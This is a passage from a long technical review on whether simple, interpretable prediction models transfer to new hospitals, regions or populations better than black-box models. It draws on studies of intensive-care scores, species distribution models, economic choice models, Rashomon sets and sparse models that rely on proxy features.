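*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) extracted 282 comparisons of AUC between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 medical studies published in 2016 and 2017. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. Signs of bias included giving the two kinds of model different inputs and tuning a model on the data later used to test it.

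The review provides little evidence about shift because few of its studies tested models on data from a new site or a later period. Twenty-nine tested their models on a random part of the original dataset, and 25 used resampling methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Only seven used any form of external validation, usually by training on earlier patients and testing on later ones. If two models tie on a random split, either could still do better at a new hospital. Fifty-six of the studies also did not discuss calibration, where Davis and colleagues found the differences.

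The review is more useful as evidence of how simple models perform before the data change, when they roughly tie with machine learning. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale, so if logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the average for machine learning could be from 0.71 to 0.78. The studies were fairly small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight cases of the outcome per input, which tends to favour simpler models. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* argues that no method is best everywhere, and that better data would improve predictions more than a more complex model would.

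Research on traumatic brain injury comes closer to a test of shift, because models can be moved between many separate studies. van der Ploeg, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2016), in *Modern modeling techniques had limited external validity in predicting mortality*, found that single decision trees, which may be the easiest models to read, did badly, with a median AUC below 0.7 in validation. The AUC varied least across studies for random forests, which are black boxes, and logistic regression, which is a linear model. The researchers concluded that nonlinear effects and interactions are too weak in this problem for modern methods to help. Gravesteijn, Nieboer and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning algorithms performed no better than regression models for prognostication*, also found no advantage for machine learning, using data on 11,022 patients from 15 studies.

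Some newer validations are too small to show which model predicts best. *Construction and clinical validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model* tested three models of poor wound healing after anorectal surgery on 152 later patients, of whom 36 healed poorly. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.874, boosted trees 0.865 and a random forest 0.853, but each 95% interval was more than 0.11 wide. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), was between 0.123 and 0.129 for all three. Predicting the average risk of 23.7% for everyone would score 0.18, which is also below the 0.25 threshold used in the study as a sign of acceptable calibration.

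### Short scores in intensive care

In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest test of short risk scores at new hospitals. Their algorithm, GroupFasterRisk, divides each measurement into a few ranges, gives each range a whole number of points and limits how many measurements a score may use. They trained scores to predict death in hospital on 30,238 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database. They then tested these scores, and older ones that hospitals already use, on eICU, a database of around a hundred thousand patients from other medical centres.

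| Score | Inputs | AUC on MIMIC-III | AUC on eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk, shortest | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk, medium | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk, longest | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | – | 0.871 |

Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE IV on MIMIC-III because the dataset lacks the admission diagnoses that the score requires. All the other scores had a higher AUC on eICU than on MIMIC-III, probably because the eICU patients were easier to rank by risk. The longest GroupFasterRisk score uses 30 more inputs than the shortest. Its AUC was 0.045 higher on MIMIC-III but only 0.020 higher on eICU, so the extra inputs helped less at the new hospitals.

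SAPS II and the shortest new score had the same AUC on eICU, but SAPS II was much worse calibrated. It predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, among both women and men. For the new score, actual deaths were within about 3% of the predicted number in both groups. Both scores are simple, so simplicity alone did not keep SAPS II calibrated. The source of the training data may matter more, since SAPS II also predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred on MIMIC-III, the dataset used to train the new scores.

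Zhu and colleagues also compared their scores with black boxes on MIMIC-III, the database used for training. A random forest with about a million parameters had the highest AUC, and the GroupFasterRisk models came close with at most 82 parameters. On eICU, however, they compared the new scores with older scores instead of black boxes. The study is good evidence that a short score can work well at new hospitals, but not that a black box would have done worse there.

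In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed a single property of the scores, forcing the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain measurements rose. For example, more bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, could never lower the risk. Scores with these constraints were more accurate on eICU than those without, possibly because the constraints removed dips and bumps that came from noise in the training records. Programmers can put the same constraints on boosted trees, so the improvement is evidence for building medical knowledge into a model, whether or not the model is interpretable.

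### Species in new regions

A species distribution model uses facts about a place, such as its temperature and rainfall, to estimate whether a species is likely to live there. Ecologists use these models to predict where an invasive species could spread, or where a species could live in a future climate. In *Assessing transferability of ecological models* (2012), Seth Wenger and Julian Olden modelled brook trout and brown trout in the western United States. They found that random forests and neural networks could fit the training data extremely well but transfer poorly, unless the researchers limited the models' complexity. Traditional linear models transferred better. Wenger and Olden put the lesson more generally in the title of a later paper, *Simpler Species Distribution Models Yield Better Predictions* (2013), but two species of trout are a narrow basis for a general rule.

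A much larger test seems to show the opposite. Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible species distribution modelling methods perform well on spatially separated testing data*, modelled 171 species in six regions, including Ontario and New Zealand. They tested each method on randomly chosen sites and on blocks of sites separated from the training data. On the separate blocks, an average of five models had the highest AUC more often than any other method. Two of the five, a penalized linear model and an additive model, are simple enough to read, but the average as a whole is not. Each method was the best for at least a few species under both kinds of split.

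Differences in tuning help reconcile the two studies. Valavi and colleagues restricted their flexible models to prevent overfitting. For one Ontario bird, they had 16 recorded sightings and 3,298 background sites, which represent the region's general conditions. An unrestricted random forest could classify only a tiny pocket around each sighting as suitable habitat. To prevent this, they trained each tree on equal numbers of sightings and background sites. In another version, they limited the trees to two levels of splits. Their linear models were also less rigid than usual because they could include squared terms. The study therefore compared restricted flexible models with slightly flexible linear ones. Wenger and Olden had also found that flexible models failed only when their complexity was not limited.

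The way researchers split the data matters too, because places close together tend to have similar conditions and species. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) explains that a random split puts neighbouring sites into both the training and the test data. A model that has memorized the training sites also looks accurate on the test sites next to them. Splitting the data into spatial blocks, separated by at least the distance over which sites resemble each other, removes most of this advantage. A random split also favours settings that let a model memorize during tuning. In *spatialMaxent*, Bald, Gottwald and Zeuss (2023) therefore chose inputs, curve shapes and penalties by their performance on separate blocks. They argue that this can improve predictions in places away from the training data.

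Moving between blocks within one region is a fairly mild shift compared with moving to another continent. *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* considers models trained in, say, America and used in Oceania or Africa. The true distribution in the target region is usually unknown, so researchers have to test the model in some other region and assume that the result will also hold in the target region. It may not, because a species can use its surroundings differently in different places. *Testing spatial transferability of species distribution models reveals differing habitat preferences* (Bennington, Dillingham and colleagues, 2024) reports such differences for Hector's dolphin around New Zealand. This is a conditional shift, and a simpler model of the dolphins' habitat in one place would not reveal their preferences in another.

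Valavi and colleagues also compared their standard boosted trees, which could include interactions, with a version limited to one split per tree. One-split trees cannot represent interactions, so together they form an additive model. The standard version did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two versions had limited room to differ, because the standard version already used one-split trees for 43% of the species, which had too few records. In MaxEnt, a popular program for modelling species from sightings alone, adding interactions slightly lowered the average AUC under both kinds of data split. For these species, an additive model would have lost little accuracy on separate blocks, and there is no sign that it would have gained much.

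### The limits of tests at new sites

Suppose a short score loses less accuracy than boosted trees when both move from one hospital to another. At the second hospital, the patients may be older, the laboratory may use different machines and doctors may order tests earlier. The result doesn't show which of these changes the score withstood, so it is a poor guide to a third hospital where only one of them applies. More patients from the second hospital would make the result more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. Separate results from many hospitals would help more, because researchers could check which differences between hospitals go with a larger drop in accuracy.

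The choice of inputs also complicates the comparison. Experts often choose the inputs of a simple score, while a black box may receive everything in the record. If the simple score then holds up better, the reason may be that a doctor left out the unreliable inputs. Zhu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by drawing all their candidate inputs from existing clinical scores. They also found that every type of model they tried, including the black boxes, became more accurate on MIMIC-III when they replaced the inputs of OASIS with 14 that GroupFasterRisk had selected.

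A fairer test would give both models the same candidate inputs, tune both on data from a hospital not used in training, and recalibrate both on the same local patients. The comparison of Epic's two sepsis models did not do this.

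## Is the loss of a simple model easier to predict?

A hospital might accept a larger loss of accuracy if it knew the size of the loss beforehand. A loss can be predictable because it stays within a narrow range across new settings, because someone can calculate it before moving the model, or because monitoring detects it soon after the move. A model can have one of these advantages without the others. If a score loses between two and four points at every new hospital, the loss stays within a narrow range, even if nobody can explain the loss or notice it in daily use.

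### The range of losses across settings

Measuring the range of a model's losses takes many settings, and medical studies seldom have more than a few. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) used 44 settings, each a group of people from an economics experiment. For each of several lotteries with two possible prizes, participants stated the guaranteed sum they valued as much as the lottery. The researchers fitted models to one group's answers and used them to predict another group's, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups.

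One of the readable models was cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people treat risk. If a lottery pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise, the theory gives it the value

$$w(p)\,v(z_1)+(1-w(p))\,v(z_2),\qquad w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

where $v(z)=z^{\alpha}$ for gains, with a similar formula and its own exponent $\beta$ for losses. The predicted answer is the certain sum with the same value. Fitting the model means choosing four numbers, and anyone can then work out a prediction on a calculator. The other readable model, expected utility theory, has one fitted number and leaves probabilities undistorted. The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted combination of the training cases, with similar cases counting most.

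Within a single group, the black boxes predicted slightly better than the two theories. Each black box had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, and prospect theory's average error was 6% higher than the forest's.

Some groups are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also divided the error of a transferred model by what a model could achieve with the new group's own data. Let $e(f,T)$ be the typical error of model $f$ on the target group $T$. Let $f_S$ be the model fitted to the source group and $f_T$ the same kind of model fitted to the target group. Then

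$$\text{normalized transfer error}=\frac{e(f_S,T)}{\text{lowest } e(f_T,T)\text{ of any method}},\qquad \text{transfer deterioration}=\frac{e(f_S,T)}{e(f_T,T)}$$

Suppose a transferred model has an error of $6, the same model has an error of $4 after it is refitted to the target, and the best refitted model of any kind has an error of $3. The normalized transfer error is then 6/3 = 2, and the transfer deterioration is 6/4 = 1.5. The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile over all pairs of groups.

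| Model | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration | Error in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 | 2.56–16.41 |
| Prospect theory | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 | 2.46–15.99 |
| Random forest | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 | 2.71–31.39 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 | 2.75–33.62 |

All four models transferred almost perfectly in their best cases, but in their worst cases the black boxes deteriorated much more than the theories and also made larger errors, as the column in dollars shows. Expected utility had the narrowest range of transfer deterioration, but its errors in dollars were about the same as those of prospect theory.

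The forest still predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but it was rarely much better and sometimes far worse, with an error up to 32.8 times as large. The two models typically perform about equally well, but prospect theory is the safer choice for someone worried about the worst case. Kernel regression, also a black box, avoided such extreme failures. Its largest normalized transfer error over all pairs was 6.8, compared with 33.2 for the forest and 6.0 for prospect theory.

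These ranges also serve as forecasts for a group nobody has studied yet. In 2023, Andrews and colleagues proved that a new result would fall inside them with a probability of at least 81%. The revised version, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), keeps the same endpoints but has a tighter proof. With $n$ groups and one used for training, the probability is now at least

$$0.9\times\frac{n-1}{n+1}=0.9\times\frac{43}{45}=86\%$$

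The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same pool of possible groups as the old ones, so it doesn't cover foreseeable trends such as a patient population that gets older every year. It also needs results from many groups. With only five hospitals, even the full range from the smallest loss to the largest would be guaranteed only a 67% chance of containing the loss at a new hospital.

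### New people or new lotteries

The wide range doesn't seem to come from black boxes learning the quirks of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with a study that had put nearly the same 28 lotteries to people in 30 countries. If the forest had been overfitting to national quirks, it should have transferred badly here too. But the ranges of error in dollars were indistinguishable across all the models, and the other two measures differed much less than before. This was a conditional shift, since the inputs stayed nearly the same and people's answers to them changed, and it hurt every model about equally.

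The 2025 version adds the reverse test. The researchers pooled the answers from all 30 countries and treated each of 24 lotteries as a separate setting, so the people stayed the same and only the inputs changed. The theories did better than the black boxes by a larger margin than in the main comparison. Training on a single lottery is an extreme test, because a forest trained on one set of inputs can predict only one number, but the theories kept their advantage when the models trained on three or five lotteries.

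An example from the paper, slightly simplified, shows the difference. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and this is the only training case. Expected utility can fit it exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Suppose instead that the lottery changes to one with a 10% chance of paying $20 and a 90% chance of paying $10, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

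This result is compatible with the theory of covariate shift, in which a flexible model with enough data does better than a misspecified simple one when only the inputs change, because the theory assumes that the flexible model has data where the new cases fall. Here the new lotteries often lay outside the training data, so accuracy there depended on whether the model extended its pattern in the right shape. Prospect theory has a suitable shape because psychologists and economists designed it for lotteries. It also isn't especially rigid, since its four numbers can approximate many patterns of answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for building knowledge of the subject into a model than for simplicity in general. A short score that an algorithm picked from hospital records may contain no such knowledge.

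Many of the forest's worst failures were also predictable. Andrews and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how many times larger the forest's error would be than that of prospect theory, using only facts about the lotteries, not the answers. A constant guess had a mean squared error of 2.57. A linear regression on facts about the training lotteries reduced this to 1.00, and a separate forest that also used facts about the test lotteries reduced it to 0.76. The most predictive yes-or-no question was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. In three groups it did not. When the models trained on one of these groups, the forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times otherwise.

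Those three groups account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 6.8%. The upper end of each range in the table leaves out only the worst 5% of pairs, so these groups may account for much of the forest's upper end of 6.42. Someone who checked the training data could have refused to use a forest trained on those groups. The forest's range shrank considerably when the models trained on more varied data, from three groups at a time, but the theories still transferred better.

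### Calculating a loss in advance

With a linear model, a person can calculate the effect of a known change in the inputs by hand. Suppose a model of length of stay adds half a day for each unit of lactate, and the hospital buys an analyser that reads two units too high. Every predicted stay becomes one day longer. If the new readings are off by $\mu$ on average, with random scatter of standard deviation $s$, and the model's errors averaged zero before, then the mean squared error becomes

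$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+b^2(\mu^2+s^2)$$

where $b$ is the weight on lactate. With $b=0.5$, $\mu=2$ and $s=1$, the error rises by 1.25. A logistic regression allows a similar calculation for each patient's risk. If the weight on lactate is 0.3, a reading two units too high multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 17%.

A hospital can get the same kind of answer from a black box by adding two units to every lactate value in its old records and running the model again. But a readable model's weights also point to changes nobody has thought to simulate. A reader can see from a large weight on lactate that the predictions depend heavily on the analyser, and that a change in an unused input can't affect them.

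The calculation works only because someone has stated what changed and assumed that everything else stayed the same. In general, the error of a model $f$ at the target hospital is

$$R_t(f)=\text{average of }\big(m_t(X)-f(X)\big)^2+\sigma_t^2$$

where $m_t(X)$ is the true average outcome there for patients with inputs $X$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is noise. Reading the model gives $f$ but not $m_t$. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to $y=x^2$, the line was $y=2x$ and its error rose from 2 to 7 when the patients changed. If the true relation had been $y=2x$ plus noise with a variance of 2, the fitted line and its error at the source would have been the same, but its error at the target would have stayed at 2. A plot of the source data would distinguish these two cases. No source data could reveal that doctors at the target hospital order antibiotics for different reasons.

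### Forecasting how a neural network will behave

Some black-box failures can be predicted. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that many networks' predictions drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is often close to the best prediction possible without looking at the inputs. For a network that estimates the risk of sepsis, this would be the sepsis rate in the training data. On very unfamiliar patients, the network would then be about as accurate as a rule that assigns everyone that rate, and a hospital that knew its own sepsis rate could calculate this accuracy beforehand.

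A linear model does not fall back on an average in this way. Its prediction keeps moving as an input grows, so an implausible laboratory value can produce a far too confident risk estimate. The networks described earlier that extrapolate in straight lines have the same problem, so the drift towards a constant is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that the network's fixed constants largely determine the output. However, many of their tests used altered images, and an input that grows very large may not weaken the signals.

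In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar inputs. They trained hundreds of transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on an artificial classification task, and different networks applied different rules to unfamiliar inputs. Using only familiar data, they looked at attention patterns, which record how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. Networks with hierarchical attention patterns were likely to apply a hierarchical rule to the unfamiliar inputs.

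The researchers disabled the patterns and found that some networks did not rely on them to carry out the rule, but the forecast worked for those networks too. The patterns therefore indicated how a network would behave without necessarily causing that behaviour. The method also needed hundreds of similar networks to learn the association from, which a hospital with one purchased model does not have. Still, the result weakens the claim that people can forecast a model's behaviour on new data only if they can read the model in full.

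### Near-best models after a small shift

Theorems about Rashomon sets offer another kind of prediction, about which models will still be among the best after a shift. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves one for covariate shift from a distribution $D$ to a distribution $D'$, when the error measure runs from 0 to 1. If

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,D')\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

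then every model within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best before the shift is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

The theorem requires a very small shift. Suppose only the average of one normally distributed input changes. The divergence is half the square of that change, measured in standard deviations, so the average can move by at most $\varepsilon/2$ standard deviations. With a margin of two percentage points ($\varepsilon=0.02$), the limit is a hundredth of a standard deviation. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the average age can change by at most about 55 days.

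By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a shift that small changes any model's error by at most $\varepsilon/4$, which is half a percentage point here. The theorem therefore applies where there is almost no loss to predict. It also holds for any class of models, including neural networks, so it gives simple models no advantage.

A companion theorem shows that if two training datasets of $n$ cases differ in at most $K$ of them, every model within $\varepsilon$ of the best on one is within $\varepsilon+2K/n$ of the best on the other. In tests on four datasets, more than 80% of the near-best models remained near-best after the researchers changed 6% of the cases. But changing 6% of the cases widens the theorem's margin by 12 percentage points, and few people would count a model that far behind the best one as near-best.

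In an earlier experiment, described in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that lists every small decision tree whose score is close to the best. The score combines the error with a penalty for each leaf. One of their datasets came from a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for an expensive restaurant. The researchers removed 1% of the cases, all from people with a particular characteristic, such as frequent visits to expensive restaurants, and scored all the trees again. Trees that had done well on the full data usually still did well, but the best tree sometimes changed.

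Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that near-best sparse trees are robust to a shift in the data. The evidence covers only a mild shift, because 99% of the cases were the same before and after, whereas a new hospital may share none of its patients with the old one. The experiment also included no black-box models, so it can't show that sparse trees are more stable than other models.

Even a stable set doesn't show which of its members will fail after a larger shift, and the set can be enormous. For one dataset on re-arrest, Xin and colleagues found about a trillion trees within 15% of the best score. Two of these trees might use different features but have nearly the same error, like the lactate and antibiotic scores for sepsis described earlier.

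### Detecting a loss early

Comparing two near-best models' predictions on new patients can give an early warning before outcomes are known. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* points out, in an analysis of deliberate attacks, that the error rates of two classifiers differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. The same limit holds for any new data. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, one must be wrong, so the two error rates add up to at least that share.

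Suppose the lactate score and the antibiotic score each misclassify 5% of patients at the first hospital but disagree on 20% of patients at the second. At least one score must then be wrong for 10% or more of the second hospital's patients, at least double its earlier error rate. The hospital would still need outcomes, or a doctor's judgement, to find out which. Agreement is less informative, because two scores that both rely on antibiotic orders can agree on every patient and be wrong about the same ones. The comparison also works with two black-box models.

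If one score fails, the hospital can switch to another near-best model without retraining. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* tested this against an attacker who altered inputs to fool the best tree. The trees whose predictions had differed most from the best tree's were the most accurate on the altered cases. But natural changes in the data aren't designed to fool one particular model, so varied alternatives may help less in a hospital than they did in this test.

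Another method monitors feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the inputs that produced it. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to distinguish attributions on new data from attributions on data like the training set. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its inputs in much the same way as before.

In a linear model with weight $b_j$ on input $x_j$, a common form of attribution is

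$$b_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j)$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the input's average in the reference data. An input with a weight of zero always has an attribution of zero, so changes in inputs that the model ignores don't set off false alarms. Attributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the predictions. If two inputs have weights of 1 and −1 and both rise by one unit, the predictions stay the same, but both attributions move.

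In the experiments by Mougan and colleagues, the shift barely affected the attributions of very shallow trees. A tree with one split depends only on whether a single input is above or below a threshold, so most changes in the data have no effect on it. This gives some support to the idea that very simple models behave more steadily when the inputs change. But steady attributions do not imply steady accuracy. The method calculates attributions from the model and the inputs alone, so a pure conditional shift leaves them unchanged. If doctors order antibiotics for just as many patients but for different reasons, a one-split tree based on antibiotic orders will keep the same attributions while its accuracy falls sharply.

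Detecting that kind of failure usually requires outcomes, and a small loss takes longer to notice than a large one. In the earlier imaginary example, the points system lost three percentage points of accuracy at a new hospital and the black box lost ten. For the drop to equal two standard errors, the hospital would need outcomes for about 830 patients with the points system but only about 60 with the black box.

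## Do sparse models also rely on spurious proxies?

A model limited to a few features can still include a proxy such as antibiotic orders. It can even depend on the proxy more, because a local proxy is sometimes the best single predictor in the training records.

### An example with one proxy

Suppose that a hospital wants to estimate the severity of an infection, $Z$, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The records contain a laboratory measurement $T$ and a proxy $P$, which reflects how much treatment the doctors ordered. Each equals the severity plus independent noise:

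$$T=Z+e_T,\quad \mathrm{Var}(e_T)=1,\qquad\qquad P=Z+e_P,\quad \mathrm{Var}(e_P)=0.25$$

The proxy has less noise because the doctors have examined the patient and know things the laboratory test misses. At a second hospital, $T$ works as before. $P$ has the same average and variance there but is unrelated to $Z$ and $T$. The table gives the mean squared errors of the best linear models from the first hospital.

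| Model | Prediction | Error at the first hospital | Error at the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | $0.8P$ | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Both features | $0.17T+0.67P$ | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Measurement only | $0.5T$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | $0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An algorithm limited to one feature picks the proxy. If it can use more features but each one adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the error, it includes the measurement only when $\lambda$ is below 0.033, because adding the measurement to a model that already has the proxy reduces the error by only that much. At the second hospital, both models that use the proxy do worse than predicting the average for everyone, and the sparser one, which uses only the proxy, does worst.

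The models' ranking depends on which feature fails. If the second hospital had a faulty analyser that made $T$ unrelated to $Z$, and the proxy still worked, the proxy-only model's error would stay at 0.20, while the two-feature model's would be 0.28 and the measurement-only model's 1.50. Sparsity is therefore a problem mainly when the features that predict best in training depend on local habits.

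The sparsest model's fault is the easiest to see because its formula has only one term to check, though experiments would have to show whether people notice such faults. The fault is harder to repair, however. Deleting the proxy from the one-feature model leaves only the average, with an error of 1.00, while deleting it from the two-feature model leaves $0.17T$, with an error of 0.72 at the second hospital. Reducing the error to 0.50 requires going back to the records and fitting a new weight for $T$.

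A proxy may also become noisier at the second hospital without failing completely. The two-feature model then stays more accurate than the measurement alone until the variance of the proxy's noise has risen from 0.25 to 1. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a proxy stands in for a cause that is missing from the records. Leaving the proxy out lowered the error only when the proxy was heavily disturbed. When the missing cause shifted instead, the proxy became more useful, because the model had no other information about that cause. This may help explain why Nastl and Hardt's models did better with all the features than with causes alone. Removing every suspicious feature can make a model less accurate if most of them are reliable.

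### How the lasso chooses among correlated features

The lasso is a common way to fit a sparse linear model. After scaling every feature to a variance of 1, it minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{mean squared error})+\lambda\sum_j|b_j|$$

where $b_j$ is the weight on feature $j$. A feature stays out of the model, with a weight of exactly zero, as long as its covariance with the model's remaining errors is below $\lambda$. In the example, these covariances start at 0.89 for the proxy and 0.71 for the measurement. As $\lambda$ falls, the proxy therefore enters first. It then explains much of what the measurement could have explained, so the measurement enters only when $\lambda$ drops to 0.38. For any $\lambda$ between 0.38 and 0.89, the lasso uses the proxy alone.

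Ridge regression instead penalizes the squares of the weights, which favours sharing the weight among correlated features. Suppose the two penalties are set to give both methods the same error, 0.23, at the first hospital. The lasso then gives the proxy six times as much weight as the measurement, while ridge regression gives it less than twice as much. At the second hospital, the lasso's error is 1.24 and ridge regression's is 0.93. This may be why Davis and colleagues' regression with an L2 (ridge) penalty drifted less, but the calculation shows only that this is possible.

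Real records can contain proxies for differences that nobody recorded. *Cluster-induced target shift and synthetic approximation for high-dimensional clustered data* (2026) studies the lasso on data that come in clusters, such as patients from several hospitals. Each cluster has its own hidden effect on the outcome. If the clusters also differ in their average inputs, a few inputs together can partly reveal which cluster a case belongs to. The lasso selects those inputs as substitutes for the hidden effect, even if they have no effect of their own. For example, a hospital with an unusually high death rate might also use one billing code unusually often, and the lasso could give that code a weight. The code would not indicate risk at a hospital with different billing practices. The problem disappears if the inputs have the same distribution in every cluster, but this is seldom true of large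 medical datasets from several hospitals.

Changing how a sparse model selects its inputs can reduce its reliance on proxies without adding inputs. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) modified LassoNet, a neural network with a penalty on the number of inputs it uses, and tested both versions on images of handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the label. Ordinary LassoNet selects inputs mainly by how much they reduce the training error, so it may keep those that carry the colour. The modified version favours inputs that stay predictive under small, deliberately harmful changes to the data. It was more robust when the link between colour and label changed, and its selected inputs varied less between training runs. Both versions used nearly the same number of inputs, so the improvement came from how the method chose them.

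This evidence comes from artificially coloured images and a network that nobody could fully interpret. A change in doctors' reasons for ordering antibiotics might not resemble a small change in the inputs. Sparsity inside a neural network doesn't guarantee good generalization either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers built on sparse internal features often generalized worse than ordinary logistic regression under covariate shift.

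### Additive models that use few or many features

Sparsity can also hide a proxy from someone reading the model. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways to fit additive models, including two versions of the explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from small trees. The standard version goes through the features in turn, so every feature can help explain the remaining error. The "best-first" version always adds the next tree to the feature that reduces the error most, which tends to concentrate the model on fewer features. The two versions were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs of 0.866 and 0.862 over ten datasets.

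On records of re-arrest in Broward County, the standard version's curves showed clear effects of race and sex, while the best-first version's showed almost none. The best-first version, which is sparser, may have captured the same pattern through stronger features that correlate with race. In that case, a reader could wrongly conclude from its nearly flat race curve that race made no difference. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell which version is closer to the real causes. They recommend the denser model for finding possible bias because it displays more effects for people to investigate.

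The sparser version also tended to do worse on small groups. On census data about income, its loss (a measure of error in the predicted probabilities) was 5.3% higher than the standard version's overall and 19.1% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "Other". These people make up less than 1% of the dataset, so a sparse model may leave out a feature that matters mainly for them because it hardly changes the average error. If such a group were more common where the model was used, the sparser version would probably lose more accuracy, but Chang and colleagues did not test the models on a new population.

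The re-arrest data are weaker evidence on this point. The sparser version's loss was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants and 2.3% lower for Native American ones, but these groups had only 31 and 11 members.

The difference in sparsity was modest, too. To measure it, the researchers removed all of a fitted model's curves and put them back one at a time, starting with the most useful, to see how quickly the error fell. A model scores about 0 if one feature accounts for the whole drop in error and about 50 if all its features contribute equally. The standard version averaged 20.4 and the best-first version 16.2. A model with only five features would be a much more extreme case of sparsity.

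The type of curve also affects whether a reader can see a proxy. In one set of intensive-care records, doctors had usually not measured how well healthier patients' lungs took up oxygen. Someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332, so 332 became a proxy for a patient whom the doctors thought healthy. The tree-based model's curve had a sharp dip in risk there. The smooth-spline additive model could not represent the dip and spread the distortion over values from 300 to 600, where a reader would have much more trouble recognizing it.

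### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example of a readable model with a dangerous rule comes from a US research project of the mid-1990s, which compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a program designed to learn readable rules produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Logistic regression learned the same pattern and gave asthma a negative weight.

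Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for patients with pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The pattern in the records was therefore real, but it reflected the risk after intensive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied asthma patients the treatment that had kept their risk low.

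In this case, using the model to decide which patients to send home would have caused the shift. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive treatment and 20% would die at home. The records show only the 5% rate. A model that predicted 5% would do well when tested on other patients from the same hospitals, and in external validation at any hospital that treated asthmatic patients the same way. To notice the problem, someone has to know about the treatment, or at least find the rule odd enough to ask about it.

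The pattern is well documented, but the explanation for it rests on medical judgement. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that doctors told the team the rule was probably a true pattern and that most of these patients had probably gone straight into hospital. A talk by Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which could also explain the pattern. The two explanations have different implications, because patients who seek care early may still do so after a hospital adopts the model, and that part of the lower risk could remain.

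The project also tested neural networks, which were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and it knew ways to correct that, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But it worried that they had learned similar patterns that nobody had found, so it did not use them on patients. It chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could change the weight on asthma to zero or make it positive. The decision was cautious, but it provides no evidence about how much harm the networks would have done.

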